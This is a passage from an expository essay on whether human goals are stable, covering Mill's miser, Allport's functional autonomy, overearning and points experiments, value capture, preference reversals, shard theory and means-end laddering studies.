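Players can also feel responsible outside a game for what they did in it. In Brenda Romero's board game *Train*, players try to move yellow pieces efficiently across the board, then realise that the pieces represent prisoners on their way to Holocaust concentration camps. Many feel complicit, although they only followed the rules.

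Camp's evidence suggests that people have only partial control over which goals they take up and when they drop them. Someone who plays a board game for the company may end up badly wanting to win, and may still be annoyed about the score hours later. The evidence comes from particular games and her own experience, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

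## How means become ends

A player who is still annoyed about the score hours later has kept a goal that was meant to last an evening. People can keep other goals of this kind for decades, and the usual example is money. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill argued that money is worth only what it will buy and is in itself no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, yet many people want it "in and for itself". Their wish to own it is often stronger than their wish to use it, and can keep growing while their desires for the things it could buy fade. Power and fame have some natural attraction, but they also help people get almost everything else they want. Mill thought that people come to want all three so intensely because they constantly associate them with the other things they desire.

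Mill also held that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so he had to explain why a miser desires money for its own sake. He argued that for the miser, money stops being a means to happiness and becomes part of it. Later philosophers objected that he had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and money is neither. Mill could have replied that owning money pleases the miser, but then money would again be a means, to the pleasure of owning it.

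The terminal-and-instrumental model can describe the miser more simply, as someone who has acquired a new terminal goal. This description gives up the claim that terminal goals are fixed. It also limits the claim that people stop wanting a means once its original purpose is gone, since that no longer holds when the means has become an end.

### Functional autonomy

In the 1930s many psychologists traced every adult motive back to a few instincts or bodily needs. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, just as a grown tree no longer draws on its seed. He called this functional autonomy.

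One of his examples is a sailor who went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A musician who once practised because somebody had mocked his playing now loves his instrument more than anything. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money. A mother who never wanted her child looks after it at first because she fears the neighbours and the law, but she comes to love it and stands by it even after it has become a disgrace to her and a drain on her savings.

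In each case the original reason is gone, but the examples don't rule out a second reason that was there from the start. The sailor took the job for the wages, but he may have enjoyed the open water from his first week. If so, he discovered something he liked, rather than turning a means into an end.

Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a long route to a goal kept using it for a time after they had learned a shorter one. In another experiment, rats whose ears had been made sticky with a chemical were still making extra cleaning movements a month later, when their ears showed no trace of irritation. Without an outcome devaluation test, results like these may show only habit, since a rat can take the long route without wanting to be on it.

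Allport's evidence about people is more relevant. People interrupted during a task in an experiment tend to return to it, even against considerable opposition, and even a trivial task can bother them until they finish it. Students who take a course because it is compulsory or conveniently timed sometimes become absorbed in the subject for life. Allport also reported that factory workers who sped up when offered a bonus kept up the pace after their employer withdrew it. The nursery school children who drew for an award, by contrast, drew less once the awards stopped. The workers may have kept working fast out of habit, without becoming any more interested in the work.

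### The demand for a mechanism

Allport's theory needs to explain why some means become ends and others do not. William McDougall, who traced motives to instincts, had raised this problem with an earlier version of the idea. If a skill can become a motive, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives. But adults have practised walking, speaking and dressing for years, and they still do these things mostly for other purposes.

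Allport accepted the criticism and changed the theory. He decided that a skill supplies its own motive only while a person is still learning it. A child learning to walk will walk for the sake of walking, and a new driver badly wants to master the car. Once driving is automatic, people do it to get somewhere. Art, science, religion and love are never finished, so they can hold a person's interest for life.

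This amendment predicts when a means is likely to become an end but doesn't explain how it becomes one. It also covers too many cases, because people abandon half-learned languages and half-knitted jumpers without regret. It does fit money, since there is always a larger sum to aim for.

Behaviourists thought conditioning already explained how means become ends. An angler who has always fished on warm June days might feel like fishing whenever he sees June on the calendar in his city home. Allport replied that this leaves people's interests to chance. Conditioning doesn't explain why someone with a strong interest seeks out opportunities for it and overcomes obstacles.

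Mill's account by association has the same difficulty as Hull's drive theory, which is that learned associations tend to fade unless they are renewed. Money is a poor test of this, because each purchase renews the association between money and what it buys. A former sailor who is now a banker and still misses the sea is a better test, since he has not earned his living from it for years. Allport pointed out that a single fright can leave a lifelong phobia, so some associations do last without renewal, though a phobia is an odd model for the love of music.

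### Earning more chocolate than one can eat

Someone who keeps earning after they have enough may have a good reason, such as saving for old age. Christopher Hsee and colleagues, in *Overearning* (2013), designed experiments that removed such reasons. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You’re Working Too Hard* (2013) describes the setup. Participants sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music and could earn chocolates by pressing a button that interrupted the music with a noise like sawing wood. High earners got one chocolate for every 20 presses and low earners one for every 120. Everyone then had time to eat what they had earned, and knew from the start that they could not take any leftovers away.

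The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. At 20 presses per chocolate, they heard about 128 bursts of noise to earn the 6.4 they didn't eat. Low earners earned 2.5 chocolates. These averages imply roughly 214 presses for the high earners and 300 for the low earners, a small difference given that the high earners received six times as many chocolates per press. Hsee and colleagues concluded that people work until they feel tired, without checking whether they have enough, and called this mindless accumulation.

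In a second experiment, participants earned jokes, which they then had to read within three minutes. The best number to earn was about 6.6, because a larger number went by too fast to enjoy. Participants who started straight away earned an average of 11.3. Those the researchers first asked to think about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were significantly happier at the end.

The effect of that question suggests that overearning was an error. If the participants had come to want jokes for their own sake, thinking about the right number should not have cut their earnings by more than a third. The question may also have hinted that the researchers expected restraint, but this would not easily explain why the people who held back were happier. A follow-up, *Mind over money* (2026), also connects overearning with inattention. Reminders of money made people overearn more, but had less effect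 on people who had done an eight-minute guided meditation.

A laboratory session is probably too short for anyone to acquire a new final end, so the experiments can't show whether years of earning produce one. Chicago Booth Review reports that Hsee considers it only possible that the results apply to ordinary work.

### Working for points

Ten years earlier, Hsee and colleagues (2003), in *Medium Maximization*, had studied what they called a medium, a token such as points or money that is worthless in itself but that people can exchange for something they want. According to AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, a summary of the paper, one group of students chose between six minutes of work for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the vanilla. In a second group, students earned 60 points for the short task and 100 for the long one.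 They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla or 100 for pistachio, so they faced the same choice, but more than half chose the pistachio.

In the expected utility formula, the points should make no difference. Suppose vanilla is worth 5 to a student, pistachio is worth 4, and each minute of work costs 0.5:

Six minutes for vanilla = 5 − 3 = 2

Seven minutes for pistachio = 4 − 3.5 = 0.5

The 60 or 100 points add no value to either option, because they can be exchanged only for the ice cream that the option already includes. Hsee and colleagues call the points' effect on people's choices an illusion of advantage. They also describe an illusion of linearity, in which points increase steadily with effort although each additional reward is worth less than the last.

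These students probably didn't want points for their own sake, even briefly. Some may have thought pistachio was the better ice cream because it required more points, which would be a mistaken belief about the prize. Others may have just compared 100 with 60. In both cases, the student would probably rather have had the vanilla, and would say so if someone pointed out that the points were useless. But the result shows how easily people can pursue a number in place of what they can exchange it for, and they pursue some numbers for much longer than the seven minutes involved here.

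### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose account of striving play depends on people putting a game's goals aside afterwards, has also studied goals that people fail to put aside. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes people with rich, subtle or still-forming values who enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, often as a number. Value capture happens when the simplified version, unmodified, comes to dominate their decisions. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen adds that technologies, as well as institutions, can capture people's values.

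His main case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings in *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings existed, students compared schools with different missions, such as legal research, corporate law or serving poor communities. Choosing between them made students think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. After the rankings appeared, most students simply tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Some had a practical reason, because employers look at rankings too. But Espeland and Sauder found that a majority seemed to care about the rank for its own sake.

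Nguyen accepts using a ranking as a tool. A student who hopes to reform immigration law may want a well-ranked school for the influence it brings, and still choose a lower-ranked one that teaches activism better. This student decides by their own values and checks from time to time whether the ranking serves those values. Capture can begin with the same sensible use. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a step counter for their health and realised years later that they had forgotten about health and were just chasing steps.

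He distinguishes two forms. In wholesale capture, people change what they say they value, as when someone enters a career for joy and ends up caring only about the pay. In application capture, they describe their values as before but measure success by the metric. For example, an academic may sincerely say she cares about understanding but judge each of her articles by its citation count.

Pursuing a metric can also do some good. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two valuable things, such as happiness and beauty, in amounts x and y. Their total worth is x + y, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. The best a person can do is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A person who pursues only x ends up with about 4.25 of it and no y. That is worse than the total of 6 for someone who started with 3 of each, but slightly better than the total of 4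 for someone who started with 2 of each. In this example, pursuing a metric harms people who were already balancing their values well, and it may help people who were achieving little of anything.

### Three readings of a means that has persisted

People may keep pursuing a means after its purpose is gone because the value they have stored for it has not been updated. If so, they need not believe anything false, and they should stop once they have time to think.

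Other people make a mistake despite having plenty of time. They may wrongly believe that the means will get them something, or they may never have asked what it is for. Correcting the belief or asking the question should stop them, and they will disown what they were doing. The people who earned too many jokes are a likely example.

The means may also have become a final end. In that case, the person knows that the old purpose is gone, has had time to think about it, and carries on without regret. They will also give up other things they want in order to continue.

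The persistence of a desire is not enough to show that a person endorses its object as an end. Allport quotes a drinker whose craving returned every three weeks while he was shut up for months without alcohol. Someone like this may understand his condition perfectly and want to be rid of it, yet still crave alcohol, so it would be odd to call drinking an end he endorses.

Sincere approval can also mislead. After wholesale capture, a law student may say that rank is what matters and mean it, having never seriously considered anything else. A better test is whether the student still thinks so after trying an alternative. Nguyen writes that when he started rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, which made him miserable. He was much happier when he looked instead for elegant climbs that he could do with control. If someone had simply asked him in the first months whether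 he valued harder climbs, he might well have said yes.

### A retired banker

Suppose a retired banker has £10 million and spends £150,000 a year, so his savings would last more than 60 years even if they earned nothing. He still trades every morning to make more money.

He might be trading because he worries about the cost of nursing care, wants to leave money to his grandchildren, or enjoys being richer than his former colleagues. If he stopped once an insurance policy covered the nursing care, then he had still wanted the money as a means to pay for that care.

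If none of these reasons applies, a month away from his desk would be informative. If he hardly thinks about trading while he is away, and drifts back to it only when he sits down at the same screens, that would suggest an old stored value or a habit. Someone could then ask him what the next million is for. If he can think of nothing, stops, and wishes he had stopped five years ago, he was making a mistake. If he cheerfully answers that it isn't for anything and is back at his desk the next day, trading has probably become an end for him.

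A friend could test whether a banker wants to have money or to make it by offering him his expected earnings for the year in exchange for not trading. Mill's miser would accept because he wants to have money, but a banker who wants to make it would refuse, much as the climber refuses the helicopter. Many real bankers would probably give mixed answers, since a person can trade partly from habit, partly from an exaggerated fear of poverty and partly for love of the work.

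### Are values strategies that have hardened?

These tests assume that there is a fact about whether the banker's trading is a means or an end. Richard Ngo, who writes about AI alignment, thinks the distinction itself is confused, and explains why with a comparison to genes. Some genes, such as those for chlorophyll in plants, are so important that evolution hardly ever changes them. They evolved early and later genes came to depend on them, so evolution could now replace them only through a change that kept everything that depends on them working. There are no terminal genes, even though calling these genes terminal, and the others instrumental for passing them on, would correctly predict that the others evolve in ways that help preserve them.

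Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. A child starts with a few values and finds strategies for serving them. Those strategies harden and give rise to further strategies, which may harden in turn. One would describe the result by saying which goals have power over which others and how hard each is to replace, without sorting them into terminal and instrumental goals. On this view, the banker's love of trading began as a strategy and is now hard to remove because so much of his life depends on it.

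*Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, a forum post replying to Ngo, keeps more of the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals. Its author suggests that some goals look instrumental because the mind supervises them closely and makes them serve the whole, while others look terminal because the mind lets them run more freely.

Other readers gave Ngo reasons to think that hardening explains at most part of why people want things for their own sake. Many people do a job for decades without coming to love it, and other things delight people the first time they try them, before any strategy could have formed. The unloved job is especially awkward for Ngo because it suggests that a goal can be hard to replace without being wanted for its own sake. A family's home, school and friendships may all depend on the job, which makes it about as hard to replace as a goal can be, but the person doing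 it may happily leave once the pension starts.

Another reader compared goals to the staff of a company. Founders hire people to help them and dismiss those who stop being useful, but some employees become hard to dismiss and change what the company is for. This fits Ngo's account of how values grow. The same reader doubted that the growth is always welcome, since founders who could prevent such changes without losing anything else might well do so. Ngo thinks new goals can combine what matters most in the old ones, so a person may gain from them. That is plausible for the musician who came to love his instrument, but less so for the people who forgot their health while counting steps.

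Another reply is that people can often replace a means while keeping the goal it served. Someone who writes to understand a subject might teach it instead, but would not accept fame in place of understanding. Ngo's view allows for this, because he ranks goals by how easily a person could replace them, though he would treat the difference between means and ends as one of degree. Yudkowsky's penicillin case suggests a sharper test, because a change of belief can end a person's interest in a means without changing the terminal goal.

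## Goals that change with the situation

According to the context-independence claim, a change of surroundings, like the change of belief about penicillin, may change what a person does but not what they ultimately want. People behave differently at work, at home and at funerals, but much of this variation is compatible with the claim.

Often the same goal calls for different actions in different situations. A commuter who wants to be on time cycles in dry weather and takes the bus in snow. Bodily needs also rise and fall, so someone may badly want water after a run and have no interest in it ten minutes later. A single utility function can represent this by assigning water a higher value when the person is thirsty. The runner also expects to get thirsty, and so packs a bottle before setting off.

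A real exception would be a goal that differs between two situations when the person's beliefs and bodily state are the same. Suppose a visitor to a zoo would pay £2 to make an animal more comfortable, but in the supermarket that evening would pay nothing extra for meat from animals that had lived better. If the visitor had forgotten about the animals, a reminder should make the visitor willing to pay £2 extra for the meat. If the reminder made no difference, and the visitor believed the money would do as much good in both places, the goal itself would seem to have changed.

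### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Gambling is useful for testing the claim because experimenters can specify exactly what is on offer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people about pairs of bets like this one:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

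The average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. Someone with a single ranking of the bets should give a higher price to the bet they chose from each pair.

| People | Price they named | Priced the long shot higher after choosing the safe bet | Priced the safe bet higher after choosing the long shot |
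|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price, for imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price, for imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price, for bets they then played | 56% | 11% |

Psychologists call this inconsistency preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that careless answers alone could not explain such a lopsided pattern. Indifference doesn't explain it either, because people in the first experiment reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

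In the last experiment, 11 of the 14 students reversed at least once, even though they had good reason to be careful. They made every choice and named every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final round. A roulette wheel then determined a buying offer for each bet. A student received the offer if it was at least as high as their price, and otherwise played the bet. Under this rule, students did best to name their true price, because a higher price could lose them a good offer and a lower one could force them to accept a bad one.

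Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little when the odds are poor. When they choose between bets, no single number is an obvious starting point, and the odds matter more.

In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had priced a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, but had chosen the safe bet every time. Lichtenstein confronted him with these answers and took him through a series of imaginary trades. He bought the long shot for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet, and sold that for 401, which left him 149 points poorer with no bet. He accepted that his answers were inconsistent. But he thought a price below 400 for the long shot would be false, and he still said he would be happier playing the safe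 bet.

The researchers interviewed 11 students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more changed one after seeing the trades, and two refused to change anything. Most therefore came to treat the inconsistency as something to correct, as someone who accepted the model as an ideal would.

### The economists' objections

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed, in their words, "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* that they listed 13 criticisms and possible flaws that might make the finding of preference reversals irrelevant to economics. They offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and checked whether participants were naming high prices as a bargaining tactic. They also thought people might have behaved oddly because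 the experimenters were psychologists, so this time economists ran the study. To their surprise, participants still reversed their preferences.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic had already reported the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Other economists raised the stakes or put the money on the desk in front of participants, and still found many reversals. Two teams finally eliminated them in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Milder experience has less effect. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let people watch the lotteries being played before they decided, which made the usual reversal less common, though still more common than the opposite one.

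It is less clear that anyone's terminal goals changed. The participants presumably wanted money both when choosing and when naming prices, and they may just have misjudged how much a bet was worth as a means of getting it. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to locate the inconsistency. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $5.50. The researchers could ask that person to choose between each bet and $5 in cash. If the person takes the cash over the long shot, they have priced the long shot too high by the standard of their own choices.

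Circular choices accounted for 10% of the reversals. The other 90% came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, mainly because people priced the long shot too high. Most people who reversed were therefore consistent when they were only choosing. They could still have a stable goal, but anyone trying to measure their utility function faces a serious problem, because the answer depends on how the question is asked.

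### Preferences constructed on request

Slovic draws a stronger conclusion, that people often construct a preference when asked for one. Tversky and Richard Thaler explained this view with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. If preferences are like the third umpire's pitches, a researcher who asks for a preference helps to create it.

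Some of Slovic's examples involve things people might value for their own sake. When Julie Irwin and colleagues asked people to choose between cleaner air and a better computer, they tended to choose the air. But when asked to price the two, they tended to put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of participants both chose the air and priced the computer higher. Slovic suggests that choosing makes people look for good reasons, and the reasons for choosing cleaner air are nobler, while being asked for a price makes people think of what computers cost.

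In another study, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer at a lower cost per life. Other participants saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. This is harder to dismiss as a mistake about means, because participants weighed lives against money so differently under the two methods.

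Preferences can also shift while someone is making a decision. Simon (2008) found that these shifts disappeared within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. This supports the idea that people adjust their preferences to get through a particular decision. But the preferences returned to where they started, so people must have had something fairly stable to return to.

Slovic applies the theory to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a home or a surgical treatment. A parent who has never put a price on clean air may have to work one out on the spot, but already knows that they want their child to live.

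### Goal priming

Research on goal priming seemed to show that people could take up a goal without noticing. In 2001 John Bargh and colleagues gave some participants a word-search puzzle with words like "win" and "achieve". These participants then did better on further puzzles than participants whose first puzzle had neutral words, apparently because the words had activated a goal of performing well. In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues repeated two of these experiments and found no effect in either.

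A meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues in 2016 combined 133 studies of priming with words and found a small average effect, of about a third of a standard deviation. Because journals are more likely to publish successful experiments, the true effect may well be smaller. The effect was larger when participants valued the goal. At most, these studies suggest that a word can briefly make people try a little harder at a goal they already have. They are poor evidence that surroundings can give someone a new terminal goal. Effects are clearer with more obvious cues, such as the picture that made people work for popcorn after they had eaten their fill of it.

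### Shard theory

In 2022 the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that human values in general depend on context. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives friendship as an example. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard", which makes a person more likely to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

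Pope and Turner use the example of a baby who likes juice to explain how a shard develops. They assume that most of the brain's detailed wiring starts out more or less random, and that an inborn circuit produces a reward when a hungry baby tastes something sweet.

1. The baby happens to grab a juice pouch and drink. The reward strengthens whatever led to this, so the baby becomes more likely to grab juice when it is in view.
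2. The baby later learns that things can be behind it. If it turns round, finds juice and drinks, the reward strengthens turning round when it believes juice is there.
3. Once the child can plan, the juice shard makes plans that lead to juice more likely to win out over others. Pope and Turner call this bidding. Other shards bid too, perhaps for staying close to a parent.

The reward strengthened the child's thoughts about juice, so the shard makes the child more likely to choose plans that lead to juice. The reward itself does not become the child's goal. The shard would make the child less likely to choose to have a wire put into the brain to stimulate the sweetness circuit, because the child would then drink less juice.

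Juice is therefore something like a terminal goal, since the child wants the juice itself and not the reward that created the desire. But in shard theory, this desire influences the child most in situations like those where the child enjoyed juice before. A utility function gives every outcome a score, whereas shards make a person more or less inclined towards the plans they are currently considering. This would explain why people struggle to list all their values, since they would have to imagine every situation that might activate one.

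Shard theory offers an explanation for behaviour that is hard to explain with the terminal-and-instrumental model. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that people's experiences of helping children were mostly face to face, so the shard formed by those experiences is most active in face-to-face situations. Similarly, a shopper on a diet may avoid the sweets aisle because they expect the sight of sweets to change how much weight they give to sweets and to health. Someone whose weights never changed could walk down the aisle safely.

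### Criticisms of shard theory

Some readers objected that the true parts of shard theory are mostly old. Neuroscientists had already described parts of the lamprey's brain as sending competing bids for control of its muscles, and other researchers had described the mind as a collection of competing agents. *shard theory is it true for humans*, an essay that compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, finds that it resembles conditioning, which psychologists have studied since Pavlov. The essay mainly objects that the theory leaves out conscious control and learning by imitation. For example, a person reaching for juice may remember that it belongs to a colleague and stop. Someone persuaded that pigs suffer can give up pork at once, despite years of enjoying it. Pope and Turner acknowledged that they had not yet covered imitation or moral reflection.

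The theory is also hard to test, because a person's shards depend on a history of rewards that nobody has recorded. It does rule out some behaviors that people don't show, such as Pope and Turner's example of becoming timid near tall sunflowers. But for a habit that people do have, a supporter can usually imagine a past reward that might have produced it. A better test would predict a difference before anyone looked for it. For example, one reader suggested that people who grew up with adults who kept their promises should be more willing to wait for a larger reward.

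Other critics think the theory underrates heredity. Twin studies attribute about half of the differences in personality to genetic differences, and a dog raised with the same experiences as a child would still end up with very different values. Turner replied that genes can influence values without specifying them, for instance by affecting how parts of the brain learn. Mathematical ability is also heritable, although presumably no gene encodes mathematical knowledge. This answers the objection, but supporters can now use another unknown factor to explain whatever people turn out to value.

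### Priorities that last for years

People's broad priorities are much more stable than the prices they put on bets. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed questionnaires that measure how important people consider values such as security, achievement and caring for those close to them. When researchers gave these questionnaires to the same people several years apart, including young adults in Italy and a large sample of New Zealanders, most kept their priorities in much the same order. Priorities do change slowly over a lifetime, but that is different from changing with the situation.

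People who differ from one another this year tend to differ in the same ways years later, which is good evidence against the view that people construct all their preferences from nothing. The wording of a questionnaire might push everyone towards the same answers, but it would not explain these lasting differences, so something about each person must persist.

However, the surveys don't test context-independence very well, because each one puts people in much the same situation, answering general questions with nothing at stake. Someone could rank caring for others first in every survey and still ignore a colleague in trouble when a deadline is close. The results are compatible both with stable goals whose influence varies and with shards that become active whenever a person fills in a questionnaire.

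### Writing the context into the utility function

John Broome's suggestion of including the context in the description of an option can make any of these findings fit the mathematics. The long shot when naming a price and the long shot when choosing then become two different outcomes, each with its own utility. But a utility function can then fit any behaviour, as with the twitching robot.

Suppose someone tosses a coin each morning to decide between tea and coffee, and over three mornings has tea, tea and coffee. Define a utility function over whole sequences:

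U(tea, tea, coffee) = 1

U(any other sequence) = 0

This person has maximised U perfectly, but a function of this kind would have fitted any of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences. Someone who always strictly prefers the same drink, and always gets it, can produce only two of them: tea every day or coffee every day. The first cup of coffee shows that this second hypothesis is wrong. No sequence of choices could have shown that U was wrong, because U depends on what the person did. U also doesn't predict the drink on the fourth morning, since one extension of it gives the top score to tea and another gives it to coffee.

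Likewise, once the context is part of the outcome, a researcher can no longer use the prices a person named to predict which bet they will choose. The student who lost 149 points no longer counts as inconsistent, because each trade can be the best one available to him in its own context. The money pump was supposed to show why people should have consistent preferences, but it can't if every pattern of behaviour counts as consistent.

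Context can still be part of a useful theory if researchers decide in advance which features matter and how. Anyone can predict, for example, that thirst after a run will make water more attractive. Slovic and colleagues similarly proposed that naming a price for a bet in money makes people give more weight to prizes that are also in money, so reversals should be less common with other prizes. When they tested this with prizes such as a week of free films or dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Shard theory would need similar rules for which situations activate which shards before it could make comparable predictions.

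## Whether human goals have a top level

Someone who chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other has trouble ranking two small gambles. According to the common-ranking claim, a single ordering settles all conflicts, including much larger ones such as between a career abroad and ageing parents at home. Psychologists have mostly studied whether such an ordering exists indirectly, by asking how a person's goals are arranged and whether anything is at the top.

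Having a top level of goals is different from being able to rank combinations of them. A person with five terminal goals might still be able to rank every mixture of them, much as a shopper can rank baskets with different amounts of bread and fruit. Another person might trace everything they do to two goals and have no idea which matters more. A utility function requires the ranking but not a single highest goal.

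### Hierarchies and networks

William Powers in 1973, and Charles Carver and Michael Scheier in 1981, described goals as a hierarchy. *A means-end chain approach to consumers' goal structures* (Pieters, Baumgartner and Allen, 1995) summarises its upper levels. A program is a familiar sequence of actions, such as buying a present for a spouse. A principle, such as being considerate, is one level higher and explains why the person buys the present. System concepts are at the top, and include a person's ideal of who they are and their sense of their relationships. The levels alone do not determine what the person does when that ideal and a relationship conflict.

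People may seldom think about the top level. Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner pointed out in the 1980s that the same act can be described at different levels, so eating can be described as chewing and swallowing or as getting nutrition. They argued that people usually think of what they are doing at a middle level, where they can control it best.

*A theory of goal-systems* (Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues, 2002) treats goals and means as connected ideas in the mind. One means can serve several goals, and one goal can have several means. A teacher, for example, might care about her health, her family and music. Cycling to work keeps her fit and saves money, which she uses to visit her sister abroad. Swimming also keeps her fit, so she could sell the bicycle and stay healthy. Her choir gives her music and company. Company helps her health, because she sleeps badly when she is lonely, and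 her health in turn helps her take part in the choir, because she can't sing with a bad chest.

A teacher's choice of means may vary while her main goals stay the same. *The quest for multifinality in goal pursuit* proposes that people with several goals in mind look for a means that serves them all, which leaves fewer acceptable means. The teacher may prefer to swim if she is thinking only about health, but cycle if she is also worried about money. Having alternatives can also weaken her attachment to a means. In two studies in *Diluting Identity*, which treats groups as means to goals, people identified less with a group when they could easily think of other groups that served the same goal. Changes in someone's choice of means are therefore only weak evidence that they lack stable higher goals.

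### Asking why, again and again

Market researchers try to trace these arrows with a technique called laddering. An interviewer asks why something matters to a person, then why that answer matters, and so on. In one published example, an airline passenger's answers went from the type of aircraft to having more space, then to physical comfort, getting more done, accomplishment and finally self-esteem.

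Pieters and colleagues used a written version to ask 51 American students why they would want to lose weight. Students could give up to four reasons, with up to three answers in each ladder. The researchers sorted the answers into 12 goals and counted how often each one led to another. The table shows six of the goals.

| Goal | Share of its links in which it was the end | Share of all links that involved it |
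|---|---|---|
| Getting slimmer | 8% | 7% |
| Health | 16% | 19% |
| Self-esteem | 53% | 30% |
| Confidence | 62% | 22% |
| Social acceptance | 75% | 17% |
| Happiness | 89% | 9% |

No goal was always an end. Happiness came closest, but few students' answers included it, and some students gave a further reason for wanting it. Many more answers included self-esteem, which was an end about as often as it was a means.

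Pieters and colleagues concluded that the structure was strongly hierarchical, since most links ran from more concrete goals to more abstract ones. But they had ranked the goals' abstractness by how often each goal was an end in the same data, which makes some imbalance in that direction almost inevitable. They also deleted the last answer when a student returned to the starting goal after one step, so the shortest circles could not appear in a ladder. Because of the three-answer limit, we can't know where the students would have stopped if someone had kept asking.

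The links seem to contain information that a list of goals lacks. The links students made accounted for 38% of the variation in how much they cared about losing weight, while the goals they named accounted for 27%. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers selected the links and goals that predicted best in a small sample.

### Answers that run in circles

Some of the students' answers still formed a circle after these deletions. *Means-End Relations* (van Rekom and Wierenga, 2002) reports a loop between self-esteem, confidence and achievement in the combined data. Students also said that looking good led to self-esteem almost as often as they said the reverse. Laddering makes such answers less likely, since each "why" pushes the person towards something more abstract.

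To avoid this pressure, van Rekom and Wierenga asked about each pair of goals in both directions. They first interviewed 20 Dutch students about choosing an employer and picked out 11 common goals, such as feeling fine, personal development and getting far in a career. Another 136 students then answered questions about all 110 possible links. In a strict hierarchy, someone who says that personal development is a means to feeling fine should not also say that feeling fine is a means to personal development. But students who reported a link in one direction were more likely to report it in the other, with odds about 3.3 times as high on average.

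Of the 126 students whose answers allowed the calculation, 70 leaned towards two-way links and 45 towards one-way links. For most individuals, the tendency was too weak to rule out chance. A survey of 146 employees at a software company, which used different goals, also found a tendency towards two-way links.

In the student study, a goal's height in the diagram from the interviews had almost no correlation with how important students said it was (−0.09). The number of links it had with other goals correlated much more strongly with importance (0.74), although both correlations are based on only about a dozen goals. In *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships* (2007), van Rekom and Wierenga recommend testing for a hierarchy before drawing one.

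A defender of the terminal-and-instrumental model can accept these loops, because two things can be useful to each other even if one or both are also ends. Suppose self-esteem helps a person feel confident, confidence helps them achieve things, and achievement raises their self-esteem. Suppose also that self-esteem is worth 7 in itself, the other two are worth nothing in themselves, and each thing gains half the total worth of whatever it leads to:

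Achievement = 0 + half of self-esteem = 4

Confidence = 0 + half of achievement = 2

Self-esteem = 7 + half of confidence = 8

All three goals have a definite worth, even though the links between them form a circle. If self-esteem were worth nothing in itself, all three would be worth 0. In the model, some worth must therefore enter the loop from outside, but the questionnaires can't show where. Students reported which goals lead to which and rated how important each goal was, but a high rating could reflect either what a goal is worth in itself or what it leads to. Some students may also have ticked a link in both directions because the two ideas seemed related.

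### Objectives that people leave out

Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1772 that hard decisions are hard mainly because people don't have all the reasons for and against in mind at once. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how many of their own objectives people could list. Students wrote down everything that mattered to them in an important decision, then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a longer list and marked which ones matched something they had already written.

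| People | Decision | Average number ticked | Average number missing from their own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 business students | Which business school to attend, already decided | 13.6 | 7.6 |
| 70 executives studying part-time | Which business school to attend, already decided | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| 28 business students | Which summer internship to take, not yet decided | 14.8 | 7.9 |

People had therefore left out slightly more than half of the objectives they later recognised as their own. In the two studies about business schools, 71% and 79% of participants had left out at least one of their five most important objectives. The internship students, who had a week to think and a reminder halfway through, rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

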